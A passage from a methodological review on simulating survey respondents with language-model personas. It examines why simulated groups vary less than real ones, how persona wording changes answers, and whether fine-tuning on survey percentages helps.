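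This can happen if a model's ratings are already too high. Suppose a model without a persona rates texts 0.100 above the human average. Black raters' average is 0.052 above the human average, so the model is 0.048 above theirs. A persona that added exactly 0.052 would reproduce the real difference, but it would put the model 0.100 above Black raters and so match them less well. Across models and personas, the more a persona raised the offensiveness ratings, the worse the match (r = −0.93).

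The reverse happened on politeness. Without personas, the models' average rating was 0.38 and people's was 0.58, so almost any increase helped. Personas generally raised the ratings and improved the match, but only 5 of 11 moved them in the direction the group actually differed. An improved or worsened match therefore doesn't show whether a persona added information about the group.

### A better estimate without personas

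Researchers and companies often validate simulated survey panels by comparing the panels' totals with those of a published survey. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested how well this method works. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and discloses a commercial interest in such panels, although the results count against the method.

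The study uses questions that let respondents select several options. The main analysis covers three questions for which the personas and the human respondents represent the same population: Americans' use of media, recent events in Americans' lives, and the issues that Germans consider most important. Three other questions have less suitable comparisons and serve only as checks. Each panel had up to 500 personas with four attributes, such as gender, age, region and education.

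Doudkin obtained the answers in three ways. In one, each persona selected the options that applied to it. In another, each persona gave a probability for every option, and Doudkin averaged these. The third used no personas. The model simply estimated what percentage of the population would choose each option, and Doudkin averaged up to 20 such estimates. The error is the average distance from the survey's percentages over all the options:

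| Method | Average error in points | More accurate than the direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Personas select options | 12.39 | 0 of 9 |
| Personas give probabilities | 5.34 | 4 of 9 |
| Direct estimate without personas | 6.27 | |

Each of the nine comparisons pairs a model with a survey question. A single direct estimate had an error of 6.45 points and was also more accurate than the personas' selections in all nine.

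On the German question, which allowed at most two choices, two models gave probabilities that added up to 620% and 760%, while real respondents' choices added up to 192%. Before Doudkin scaled them down, these probabilities were less accurate than the personas' selections. The figure of 5.34 includes this correction.

Personas never chose 66 of the 128 answer options, counting each option once for every model tested on it. In the United States, 22.1% of real respondents had visited an emergency room, but no persona had in two of the five models' panels. On the German question, 23% of people named immigration, but no persona did in two of three panels.

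Chance can't explain the gap for emergency rooms. The 500 personas shared only 57 to 120 distinct profiles, and repeated answers from the same profile were nearly identical. But even with only 57 independent people, each with a 22.1% chance of having visited an emergency room, the probability that all of them would answer "no" is less than one in a million. A likely explanation is that the model gives each persona its most probable answer, which is "no" for almost every profile.

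Matching published totals is therefore not evidence of conditioning. In the pollster's table, a model that gave 52% for both graduates and non-graduates would get the total exactly right and both groups wrong. A model might also reproduce the total from its training data, since the national results are public, and Doudkin could not rule this out.

### The right order at the wrong level

A better test of whether a persona adds useful information is whether its answers are closer to the group's real answers than the national figures are. Doudkin ran this test on the question about life events, with three narrow demographic groups whose results no one had published. The national figures, which ignore the group's attributes, were the most accurate. They were off by 7.00 points on average, compared with 7.47 for the direct estimate without personas and 7.65 for the better of the two persona methods.

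Doudkin then tested 30 more groups with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The national figures were again more accurate than either persona method. But when the models gave probabilities under the persona prompts, they ranked the groups fairly well. For a typical option, the correlation between the predicted and real differences among groups was 0.79 for Claude and 0.86 for Gemini. The main problem was that the probabilities for a given option tended to be too high in every group or too low in every group.

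Suppose that 10%, 15% and 20% of three groups have moved house, while a model says 16%, 21% and 26%. The order and the gaps are correct, but every figure is six points too high. A researcher who knew the true figure for one group could subtract six from the others. Doudkin tried this correction, using between one and ten groups with known answers to adjust the rest. The average errors in points were:

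| Groups with known answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | National figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 5.09 | 4.85 |
| 1 | 5.62 | 3.52 | 4.85 |
| 5 | 4.55 | 2.90 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 4.42 | 2.77 | 4.87 |

This is the best evidence in the study that the personas carried information about groups, and it agrees with what Occhipinti and colleagues found for Black raters judging offensiveness. It is tentative, though, because Doudkin designed the analysis after seeing the first results and chose groups that differed widely, which tends to raise the correlations. The national figures are also an easy standard to beat, since a statistician with the same survey data would instead fit a model that estimates each group from similar ones. On a second US question, however, two of four models were more accurate than the national figures even without a correction.

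The correction worked much less well when the personas selected options. With ten known groups, the errors were still 7.45 points for Claude and 6.99 for Gemini. Selections varied between groups for only 4 or 5 of the 13 options, so for most options the correction had no ranking of groups to use.

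## Why do simulated groups vary less than real ones?

A group's conditional distribution includes its members' disagreements as well as their average opinion. In the pollster's table, 80% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates agreed with the proposal, so knowing someone's education still leaves their answer quite uncertain. The law of total variance splits the variation in answers X into two parts, where c is the group:

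Var(X) = Var(E[X | c]) + E[Var(X | c)]

The total variance in answers is the variance between the groups' averages plus the average variance within groups. If "agree" counts as 1 and "disagree" as 0, the total variance for the pollster's 100 people is 0.250. Of this, 0.034 is between graduates and non-graduates, and 0.216, or 87%, is within the two groups.

A model that always gave each group's most common answer could exaggerate the differences between groups or erase them. In this example, all the graduates would agree and all the non-graduates would disagree. Total variation would fall only to 0.210, but all of it would be between the groups, at six times the real amount. If 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates really agreed, the same model would make everybody agree, leaving no variation at all.

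### How much variation is missing

In an extreme case, GPT-4 put more than 95% of the probability on one answer to Li and colleagues' immigration question for nearly every group. Li and colleagues also describe a study by Boelaert and colleagues (2025) in which models' answers varied much less between subpopulations than people's did. Boelaert and colleagues call this pattern "machine bias" because the errors were hard to predict and mostly didn't reflect the biases of particular social groups.

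*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared simulated and human answers in four datasets with more than 400,000 participants and 6,000 survey questions and experimental outcomes. In three of the datasets, the standard deviation of the simulated answers to a typical question was between 50% and 65% of the human one, which means the simulated answers had about 25% to 42% of the human variance. The spread was closer to the human one in the fourth dataset, which uses election-study questions from Argyle and colleagues' work, but the models used too few of the answer options there too.

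Increasing the spread of the simulated answers to match the human spread wouldn't make them realistic, because the distributions also differ in shape. Ahn and colleagues split the squared distance between the simulated and human distributions into differences in average, spread and shape. In the three datasets where simulated answers varied less than human ones, shape accounted for 31% to 40% of that distance.

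The remaining variation can also come from the wrong source. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses personas based on 30 survey respondents and has 31 models answer a question about disliking change, 20 times per persona. The standard deviation was 0.55 for the personas' average answers and 0.83 for people's answers. This comparison overstates the gap, because averaging 20 answers removes the variation within each persona, while the human figure still includes variation within each person.

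The models' answers depended heavily on one line of the persona, which described how personally relevant the changes were to the respondent. The correlation between relevance and dislike of change was −0.72 in a typical model but −0.14 among 263 people. Squared, these correlations mean that relevance accounted for roughly half of the variation in dislike between personas, but only 2% between people.

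### Predicting an individual's answers

Ahn and colleagues also tested whether models capture differences between individuals. In the studies in their main dataset, a model answered the same questions as each participant, using a persona built from that participant's answers to an earlier survey. The analysis covers 1,728 people and 133 questions.

The models' average answers correlated well with the human averages across questions (0.78). But a model can achieve this by learning only which things people in general rate higher. Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted each question's human average from both sets of answers, and the squared correlation between the remainders was 3.05%.

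People aren't fully consistent either. When participants answered questions twice, about 53.6% of the variation in these deviations was stable, which sets a ceiling for any model. The best prompt Ahn and colleagues found raised the score to only 4.44%. The other participants' average answers also predicted a person's answers better than the model did (mean correlation 0.45 versus 0.34).

The personas did carry some information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues shuffled the personas among the participants of each study 10,000 times, and the highest score from any shuffle was 0.028%.

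Even a model that followed the conditional distribution perfectly could get a low score. Suppose a persona explains 20% of the variation in people's answers. If the model draws each answer at random from the correct distribution for that persona, its answers will have a correlation of 0.20 with those of the matching individuals, and the squared correlation will be 4%. A model that always gave the persona's average answer would have a squared correlation of 20%, but the standard deviation of its answers would be only about 45% (√0.20) of the human one.

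There is thus a trade-off between predicting individuals accurately and reproducing realistic variation. The 3% is a serious problem for anyone who wants a digital copy of a particular customer or patient. But it is weaker evidence against the conditional reading than the narrow spread of the answers, because a faithful simulation of a group could have a low score but would still vary as much as the real group.

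Ahn and colleagues argue that the score is low because a persona stays the same from question to question, so it mainly shows whether somebody tends to be above or below average overall. They found that stable differences between people accounted for 4.9% of the variation in the size of the models' errors, while stable combinations of a person and a question accounted for 44.0%.

This doesn't show that personas lack the necessary information. Being a Republican is a fixed attribute, but it predicts above-average support for some policies and below-average support for others. Ahn and colleagues' own highest score, 10.77%, came from four election-study questions, and the party and ideology questions provided most of the signal.

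### Always giving the commonest answer

Li and colleagues explain the missing variation with what they call the accuracy-optimization hypothesis. They consider a model that has no information about a user's belief and succeeds if its answer matches that belief. The chance of a match is their accuracy score U, which adds up the products of people's shares pᵢ and the model's probabilities qᵢ. If p₁ is the largest share, then

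U = Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ Σ p₁qᵢ = p₁ Σ qᵢ = p₁

The inequality holds because no share is larger than p₁, and the last step follows because the model's probabilities add up to 1. The model reaches this maximum by always giving the most common answer. If 70% of a group agree and 30% disagree, always answering "agree" matches a random member 70% of the time. Answering "agree" 70% of the time and "disagree" 30% of the time matches only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

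The proof is correct, but pre-training doesn't maximize matches. It minimizes log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. If the model gives "agree" a probability of q, its expected loss is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which is true only when q = 0.7. The two objectives therefore favour different answers to the same question:

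| Probability of "agree" | Expected matches | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 66% | 1.10 |
| 99% | 69.6% | 2.00 |
| 100% | 70% | infinite |

In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) uses the general form of this result to argue that base models are the right tool for simulating people. The loss above the minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one and is zero only when the two are the same. Li and colleagues write that language models learn to maximize the accuracy or likelihood of their outputs, treating these as one goal. Their hypothesis explains the lower variation if models maximize accuracy, but not if they maximize likelihood, so text prediction can't be the whole explanation.

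A lack of information about groups wouldn't explain the low variation either. Suppose a model can't distinguish graduates from non-graduates but has the correct overall share of people who agree, 52%. It minimizes its log loss by giving both groups a 52% chance of agreeing. The groups then look too similar, but each varies slightly more than it really does, with a variance of 0.250 instead of the true average of 0.216, and the total variation is correct. This lack of information could produce the small differences between subpopulations that Boelaert and colleagues found, but not groups whose members all give the same answer.

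Li and colleagues consider the rival explanation that some people and opinions are over-represented in the training text. If one opinion dominates online, even a perfect text predictor will give too little weight to the others. But this should affect base models at least as much as the assistants built from them.

Training with rewards can narrow a model's distribution of outputs, even with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards of 1 and 0 and a penalty of strength β. The ideal result of this training multiplies the starting probability of every rewarded output by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

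Suppose a base model correctly splits its answers 70/30 between "agree" and "disagree", and its developer then rewards only the majority answer. With β = 0.25, the odds of "agree" rise from 7:3 to about 127:1, so the model gives that answer 99% of the time. Real training rewards helpful or correct responses rather than majority opinions. The example shows only that a model can start with the correct distribution and lose it, so experiments are needed to find out whether this happens to survey answers.

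### Base models and assistants

The largest comparison so far supports the view that post-training makes models worse at simulating people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, then measured the log loss of base models and their post-trained versions on those responses. Log loss penalizes a model for being too sure of the most common answer, as the table above shows.

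The base model did better in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues express the differences as Cohen's d, which divides a difference in averages by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images as well. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. But the gap has grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models have kept improving.

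Post-training must also change which answers the models favour, as well as narrowing their range. If it only turned a 70/30 split into 99/1, the most probable answer would stay the same, and the model would predict people's choices at least as accurately as before. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people's choices less accurately than base models did, with the largest gap in experiments on language and on reasoning. They suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the human biases that base models pick up from text.

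Kang reaches a similar conclusion from conversations. Across several collections of dialogue, base models gave better estimates of what people would say next and preserved more of the variety in their words and meanings. Kang blames much of the reported failure of simulation on instructing an assistant to play a person. Occhipinti and colleagues' results fit this view, since personas brought 10 of 11 base models closer to the groups' ratings but only 5 of 12 instruction-tuned ones. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) also conclude that alignment training reduces variety.

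Social scientists nevertheless tend to use assistant models, which are easier to get and to prompt. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) compared aligned and unaligned versions of six open models to show how much this choice affects simulations of people's attitudes.

Even with a base model, however, a persona doesn't help predict an individual's responses. Binz and colleagues preceded each transcript with an interview giving facts such as the participant's age, gender, nationality and education. The effect on prediction was negligible for both base and instruction-tuned models, ranging from d = −0.02 to 0.02. This is unsurprising for many of the tasks, such as deciding whether "seaplane" is an English word. But the effect was just as small in experiments on development, where age is known to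 matter.

Oh and colleagues studied how one kind of post-training affects personas. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the model's answer is correct, usually in mathematics or coding, and rewards it if so. The program ignores the style of the answer. But some styles lead to correct answers more often than others, so the training also selects among styles. If μ is the chance that a style leads to a correct answer, the ideal result of training multiplies that style's probability by

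1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)μ

and then rescales. Imagine that a model writes like a small child half of the time and like a mathematician the other half, and that these styles give correct answers 10% and 90% of the time. With β = 0.25, training reduces the share of childlike answers from 50% to 11%, although nobody penalized them for being childlike.

The experimental evidence for this mechanism is modest. Oh and colleagues told two models to solve problems as a kindergartener and had a third model judge which one sounded more like a kindergartener. The judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained with verifiable rewards, in 50.2% of comparisons, and the much larger Qwen3-32B, which was, in 33.0%. Because those models differ in many other ways, a more controlled test is to give one model different kinds of training and score how consistently it stays in character. When they did this, the score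 fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after training with verifiable rewards, but it fell further, to 2.53, after ordinary training on correct solutions. It rose to 3.41 when they included personas in the prompts during training with verifiable rewards.

These results show that training unrelated to personas can weaken a model's ability to adopt them. They are only indirect evidence about opinion surveys, because survey questions have no correct answers for a program to check.

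### Stating percentages and drawing answers

A model may produce too little variation because it lacks information about a group's opinions, or because it can't turn that information into varied answers. Researchers can separate these causes by putting the correct distribution in the prompt.

Meister and colleagues told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads, then asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the ones given, although the models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages. Since the prompt contained the correct probability, missing knowledge can't explain the error.

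Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found an even more extreme version in repeated sampling. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 times, in separate calls, to answer "1" with 45% probability and "0" otherwise. It answered "1" twice. When the requested probability was 49%, it answered "0" nearly every time, and above 50% it switched to "1". Seven other models behaved similarly.

The requested percentages also overrode strong preferences for particular words. When Gemini was asked to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal probability, it strongly favoured "sun". It stopped answering "sun" when the requested probability of that word was lowered to 49%.

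A more realistic task shows that models can fail even after reasoning correctly. Yang and Zhang gave models a fragment of genetic material that matched gene A and gene B equally well, and asked them to assign it to one of the two. So far, 1,000 fragments had matched only A and 1,500 only B, and the final counts were supposed to reflect the true proportions. All five models worked out that they should choose A 40% of the time, but then chose B almost every time.

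Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum had almost no effect on the coin task. One likely reason is that temperature changes how randomly each token is chosen, but once a model has written that B is more probable, "B" is by far the most likely next answer. A simulated survey with a separate chat for each respondent could fail in the same way, so when Doudkin's personas never chose an option, that doesn't prove the models lacked information about how often people choose it.

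Asking for several answers in one reply helps, but it makes the replies too much alike. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers, the first was still almost always the more probable one, and the second tended to compensate for it. With ten answers per reply, Gemini's overall proportions were fairly close to the requested ones. Replies should still differ by chance. If each answer has a 15% chance of being "1", ten answers should contain exactly one "1" about 35% of the time and three or more about 18% of the time. Most models produced exactly one far too often, and Qwen 3 produced none in 98.8% of its replies. A researcher who simulated many small surveys this way would find too little difference between them and underestimate the margin of error.

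The model isn't given the correct distribution of real opinions, so missing knowledge also matters. Meister and colleagues define a knowledge-to-simulation gap as the percentage by which a model's error rises when it writes 30 answers in a row instead of stating percentages. The gap was 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Some of this increase is unavoidable with only 30 answers.

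GPT-4's results suggest how large the two problems are. Its error falls by more than half when the estimates come from percentages it states rather than from its token probabilities. The remaining total variation distance of 0.229 is mostly due to missing or inaccurate knowledge, although a model might also be bad at expressing what it has learned as percentages.

That remaining error is large. On the questions about US politics and books, crowd workers' guesses about how various groups would answer were an average distance of 0.250 from the groups' actual answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's lower error encouraging, since nobody would base social science on people's guesses about each other.

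Some of the models' inaccurate knowledge is stereotypical. When given a Democrat persona, models estimated a 13% chance of answering "very unlikely" to read a given book, while 33% of real Democrats gave that answer. They estimated a 25% chance of answering "very likely", while the real figure was 12%. Meister and colleagues recommend having the model state percentages and using a separate program to draw answers from them. This would solve the sampling problem, but the answers would still overstate how likely Democrats are to read the book.

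### Thirty answers to one question

Models also vary less than people when judging probabilities. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) uses 210 pairs of statements adapted from part of an existing test of common-sense reasoning, such as "A drought occurred in the region" and "The crops perished". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely the second statement was given the first, on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each pair 30 times.

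The models' ratings almost never varied as much as people's, and Gemini 3's varied less than people's on every pair. The models also tended to avoid the middle of the scale. They came closest to people's ratings when people agreed that something was very likely or very unlikely, and did worst when people were unsure. In a preliminary test, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same rating every time.

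Some of this difference comes from the design. Thirty ratings from one model without a persona are more like one person answering 30 times than like 30 people, so they should vary less. Kamath and colleagues therefore tried persona prompts on 30 of the pairs, but the ratings still varied less than people's. Raising the temperature didn't work either, because the models often began to write endless random text before their ratings became as varied as people's.

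Persona prompts could have restored the variation in two ways. Different personas might have given different ratings, or the model might have varied its ratings within each persona, as people with the same background do. A person's age or education probably does little to predict whether they expect a drought to destroy crops, so most of the variation would have had to come from within each persona. Even a persona that matched its group's average rating exactly would leave out most of the disagreement if it gave that rating every time.

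The pooled ratings of all eight models came closer to the human distributions, though not as close as the ratings of a second group of people. The pooled ratings varied more because the developers had built different models, and differences between models are a poor substitute for the reasons people disagree.

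## Does it matter how the persona is described?

Two persona prompts that name the same group can produce different answers, because a persona prompt conditions the model on words about an attribute rather than on the attribute itself.

### Having an attribute and mentioning it

People who announce their religion before they answer a question aren't a random sample of believers. Take 100 invented believers who write about a proposal to give public money to religious schools:

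| | Number | Share who agree | Number who mention their religion first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout | 20 | 90% | 10 |
| Nominal | 80 | 40% | 4 |

If the decision to mention religion depends only on devoutness, then

P(agree | believer) = 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.50

P(agree | believer who mentions it) = (10 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.40) / 14 ≈ 0.76

A pollster wants the first figure. A perfect text predictor that reads "As a believer, I think" should give the second. Bayes' rule shows when the two are equal:

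P(agree | believer, mention) = P(agree | believer) × P(mention | agree, believer) / P(mention | believer)

The last two terms cancel only if believers who agree mention their religion as often as believers in general do. In the example, 21% of those who agree mention it, compared with 14% of all believers, which raises the answer by half.

No single correction would fix this bias, because its size depends on the question. Hardly anyone mentions their religion before giving an opinion on parking fees, and those who do probably think the two are related. Mentioning an attribute therefore suggests that it is relevant. A simulated survey attaches religion to every question, even where people would rarely mention it. This may partly explain why GPT-4's answers on abortion switched when Li and colleagues added religion to the persona.

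Relevance also depends on the situation. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) contrasts two prompts about the same invented woman, who is looking at an advertisement. One lists her race, age, income and other attributes. The other adds that her main concern right now is her distrust of medical institutions and clinical research. The second prompt specifies which part of her identity matters, but it also reveals much of the reaction the model is supposed to predict.

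"You are a Catholic" is an instruction to play a part, which makes it different from both an attribute and a mention. An actor playing a Catholic has to make the character recognisable, while most Catholics filling in a questionnaire about parking give no sign of their religion. A model that treats the prompt as a role might therefore exaggerate whatever sets the group apart. Researchers can test this indirectly by comparing prompts that should produce the same answers if only the attribute mattered.

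### Statements, names and earlier conversations

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of revealing a user's gender, race or age to a model. Four of them stated the attribute outright or gave a name typical of the group, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). The other two put a conversation before the question, written either by a real user from the group or by a model imitating one.

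Seven models then answered 1,666 questions from four tasks. They gave advice on topics like health and salaries, checked medical claims, judged whether the writers of Reddit posts were at fault, and wrote about political issues. The attributes describe the person the model is helping rather than a person it is playing, so the results apply only indirectly to persona prompts.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares how far each cue shifts a model's behaviour, and finds only moderate correlations between cues for the same group. The answers themselves correlate at 0.91 to 0.96 across cues, but this doesn't show that the cues are interchangeable. These correlations would be high even if the models ignored the user's attributes, because a question that gets a "yes" with one cue usually gets a "yes" with another.

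Weeber and colleagues also tested whether the answers differed significantly between groups. They did this for 24 combinations of task and attribute, counting the advice questions as five tasks:

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Attribute stated in the user's message | 20 |
| Earlier conversation by a real user | 9 |
| Name in the system prompt | 1 |

A study could therefore find bias almost everywhere or almost nowhere, depending on the cue, and the direction of the bias could change too. When the cue was earlier conversations, Black users often got higher scores than White users, but explicit statements of race reversed that gap on the Reddit posts and the political texts.

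We should expect some difference between names and statements, because a name is weaker evidence. If 90% of the people with one name are women and 90% of those with another are men, the answers for the two names should differ by 80% (0.9 − 0.1) of the real difference between women and men. This reduction could hide a few small differences, but it is very unlikely to cut their number from 20 to 1. The position of the cue may also matter, since the system prompt comes earlier.

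Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an explicitly stated attribute as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer, even when the attribute is irrelevant to the question. This is the relevance effect again, although they didn't test it separately. The earlier conversations are also an imperfect benchmark, because there were only five per group and their topics weren't controlled. Some of the nine differences may therefore reflect what those particular users talked about.

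### Three ways to assign a role

Lutz and colleagues studied prompts in which the model plays the person. They reviewed 47 earlier papers, of which 30 addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), 14 used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and only 4 used an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about gender and race. They then tested each of these formats with three ways of stating the attributes: a plain description, a form-like list of categories, and a title with a surname.

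In the study, five post-trained models first wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles. The measure of stereotyping was the number of "marked" words, which appear significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. Typical examples were "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for several non-White groups. Using names instead of plain descriptions reduced the count by 4.5 to 18.9 words, depending on the model. Using the interview format instead of "You are" reduced it by 3.5 to 15.3 words.

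The wording had an extreme effect on one model, OLMo-2-32B. The prompts were in English and said that the persona lived in the United States. When Lutz and colleagues told the model to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of the self-descriptions were mainly in a language other than English, compared with none when they gave the same description in an interview.

The effects on survey answers were much smaller. Lutz and colleagues compared the models' token probabilities with real groups' answers to 100 questions from the Pew Research Center. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. The table shows the statistically significant changes, where a negative number means a closer match:

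| Model | Interview instead of "You are" | Name instead of description |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −0.013 | −0.010 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.009 | none |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.006 | none |
| Llama-3.3-70B | none | none |

On average, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did no better than random answers. Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of the probability on one option in 88% of cases, and changing the format is unlikely to fix this.

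Names may reduce stereotyping partly because they give the model less information about the group. Lutz and colleagues used Jeanbaptiste as a surname associated with Black Americans, but one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. They also had no self-descriptions by real people for comparison, so fewer marked words don't necessarily mean that a model's descriptions are closer to how people describe themselves.

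The case for interviews is stronger because they reduced marked words in all five models and improved the survey match in four. But they also made models break character more often. For some combinations of prompt and group, Gemma refused or answered as an AI every time it was asked for a self-description. Lutz and colleagues had to exclude such texts from the word counts.

### Giving the persona a life story

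A first-person life story comes closest to the evidence that the latent-persona theory assumes, because a base model can treat it as an author's text and continue in the same voice. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) collected about 10,000 such stories by having language models answer "Tell me about yourself". In one, the narrator grew up poor in the backwoods and remembers a mother who spent the grocery money on roses.

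Such stories don't always reveal the narrator's age or education. Moon and colleagues therefore added demographic questions to the end of each story and sampled several answers to estimate the probability of each attribute. They then scored how well each story matched a real survey respondent by multiplying the probabilities of that respondent's attributes. If the estimates for a story were 80% for being a woman and 50% for being over 65, its score for a woman over 65 would be 0.40. In the version below, each respondent got the highest-scoring story, even if other respondents got the same one. The final prompt contained the story and the respondent's attributes, followed by the survey questions.

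Moon and colleagues compared this with two kinds of attribute list, a short biography and a series of questions and answers. These are the average Wasserstein distances from the human answers, using whichever list was better for each survey:

| Survey topic | Llama-3-70B, list | Llama-3-70B, story | Mixtral-8x22B, list | Mixtral-8x22B, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and biomedical issues | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
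| Politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.392 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.237 | 0.320 |

With Llama, the stories reduced the distance by 3% to 10%. With Mixtral, they reduced it on one survey but did worse than the better list on the other two. When Moon and colleagues instead had a model write each story to fit a respondent's attributes, the stories beat both lists on two surveys with Mixtral and on none with Llama. All of these distances are well above the 0.057, 0.091 and 0.081 measured between random halves of the human sample.

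The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 18% in matching answers and 27% in matching the correlations between them. The results section gives the same percentages for a different comparison, between stories matched to respondents and stories assigned at random. On the food survey, randomly assigned stories gave Llama a distance of 0.270, worse than either list, so a life story can help, but only if it is matched to the respondent.

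Later research gives little support to the idea that more detailed personas are generally better. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that rich backstories improve the match to answer distributions, but that combined attributes can interact or make personas more alike, depending on the task. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. For each persona, they averaged the model's internal activations over its answers, then measured the distances between these averages. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance was about 60% smaller for the most detailed personas than for the simplest.

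Correct conditioning would do the opposite to the personas' average answers. In a real population, dividing groups more finely can't reduce the variance between their averages, as long as each group counts in proportion to its size:

Var(E[X | age, gender, education]) ≥ Var(E[X | age, gender])

The shrinking distances are between activations rather than answers, so they don't violate this rule by themselves. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that more detailed personas predicted less accurately in a marketing task. Personas with only an age and a gender averaged 61.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% for profiles written by experts. They tested attribute profiles rather than matched life stories, so this doesn't refute Moon and colleagues' results with Llama.

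### Effects on how the model does its task

A person's favourite colour is almost unrelated to their ability in mathematics, so mentioning one in a prompt should leave a model's accuracy unchanged. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Principled Personas*, using nine models and 27 tasks that have correct answers. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The typical effect is smaller, because the researchers recorded the most harmful of the names and colours for each task. But correct conditioning on a group can't produce a large drop when the added detail is irrelevant.

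In Weeber and colleagues' study, too, every type of cue lowered accuracy on the Reddit posts, by up to seven points compared with no cue. A difference between answers with and without a persona may therefore come from the mere presence of personal details. Comparing two personas, or a persona with an irrelevant one, better isolates the effect of the attribute.

Professional roles have a larger and more consistent side effect. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected requests in which real users had assigned a model a role, and made a second version of each without the role. Both versions contained the same strict rules, such as writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a given phrase, and a program checked whether the response followed them.

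Adding a role lowered the share of responses that followed the rules in all eight models, by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 30 for Llama-3.3-70B. Adjusting for response length made almost no difference. Compliance fell more for rules about the content of the text than for rules about its outer format. The same roles raised the four Qwen models' scores for expert depth by 18 to 20 points but barely changed Claude's.

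A real cardiologist might also ignore a ban on commas, so part of the decline could be faithful imitation. But the role changed how the models carried out the request as well as whose expertise they imitated. This could affect simulated surveys, which often tell the model to reply with only one of the listed options. The decline is probably smaller there, since less than 1% of the responses in Weeber and colleagues' study were invalid, and most of their questions asked for a single word or number.

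## Can training or calibration make persona answers follow real distributions?

Rewording persona prompts has brought answers only slightly closer to those of real groups. Some researchers therefore use real survey answers to train the model, to correct its results or to choose the personas.

### Training on percentages

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on data for a particular task. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models on examples that each contain a survey question, a group and the percentage of that group that chose each option. The prompt names the group, such as people who live in the southern United States, and labels the options A, B, C and so on. Training moves the model's probabilities for these letters towards the group's percentages.

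The loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where pⱼ is the group's share for option j and qⱼ is the model's probability:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ)

Reverse KL swaps p and q. For the pollster's graduates, 80% of whom agree, the two losses in bits are:

| Model's probability of "agree" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 65% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
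| 95% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.32 |

Forward KL penalizes a model more than twice as much for giving the majority answer 15 points too much probability as for giving it 15 points too little. The penalty is infinite if the model gives the minority answer zero probability, whereas reverse KL penalizes that no more than a 50/50 guess. Forward KL therefore targets the overconfidence that makes simulated groups vary too little.

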